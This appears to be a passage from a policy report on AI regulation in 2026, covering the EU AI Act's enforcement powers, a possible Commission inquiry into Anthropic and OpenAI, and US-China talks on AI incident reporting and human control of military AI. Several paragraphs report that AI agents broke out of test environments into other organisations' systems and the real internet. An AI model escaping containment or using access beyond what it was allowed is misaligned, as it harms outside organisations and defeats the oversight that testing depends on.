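Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, observes that Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon could not have taken the same form in Europe. One reason is that the European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, doesn't cover military uses, which remain a matter for member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models but has no army that would use them.

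Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

Before it fines a developer, the European Commission must present its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel or change it. Anthropic, by contrast, learned from social media that its own government had banned it. The European procedure is fairer but will probably be slow, and a company could release several new models before a case about an old one ended.

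The Commission may soon use these powers against Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both how they contain and test their models, after each disclosed that AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Neither company has been found to have broken the Act.

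Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to these tests because it exempts research, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption covers testing a model before it goes on sale, but not "testing in real world conditions". Anthropic's tests were meant to run in a simulation and reached the real internet by mistake, so it's arguable whether the exemption applies. If the companies win that argument, the Commission's powers will start only when a model goes on sale, although the break-ins show that a model can do damage before then.

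Europe's influence over both companies comes from the size of its market. Neither company is European, and the Commission can't count on being able to inspect an American laboratory, but it can make them choose between following its rules and losing European customers. That threat weakens if European businesses come to depend on the models, because a ban would then hurt those businesses too. Still, the Commission could hold an American developer to account when Washington was unwilling to.

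### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China also discussed AI at two summits in the autumn. The summits produced several promising descriptions, but these came from different sources and varied in precision.

| What the governments are said to have agreed | Who described it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (September) | The United States | Announced after the summit |
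| Some "joint guardrails" for AI (November) | President Trump | No details |
| Keeping AI "always under human control" (November) | China | A general aim in China's account of the talks |
| Always involving humans in military decisions made with AI (November) | Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary | In no written statement released after the talks |

Axios reported the September announcement in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) gives Trump's and China's accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen. A Voice of America report is the source for the difference between Bessent's description and the written record.

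The incident channel may be the most useful of the four, even though it limits neither country's AI. The break-ins of 2026 showed that a model can attack an outside organisation when nobody has told it to. If an American model did this to a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an act of war. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after messages between them had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. However, either government could also use the channel to give a false explanation.

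A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be more ambitious. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The promise Bessent described would extend that principle to every military decision made with AI, and it would be very hard to verify. If an AI system proposes 600 targets in an hour and one officer must approve each one, the officer has six seconds per target. The officer is involved but may not be exercising much judgement, and an outside inspector could not easily tell whether they were.

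Such an understanding can still influence a government that expects its rival to reciprocate. But neither side can accuse the other of breaking a promise that appears only in an official's remarks, and a later official can deny that anyone made it. The understanding Bessent described resembles one of the two limits that started the Anthropic dispute. The Pentagon refused in February to let a supplier's contract rule out lethal autonomous warfare, yet by Bessent's account the president accepted a similar principle in November in talks with China, where no court could enforce it.
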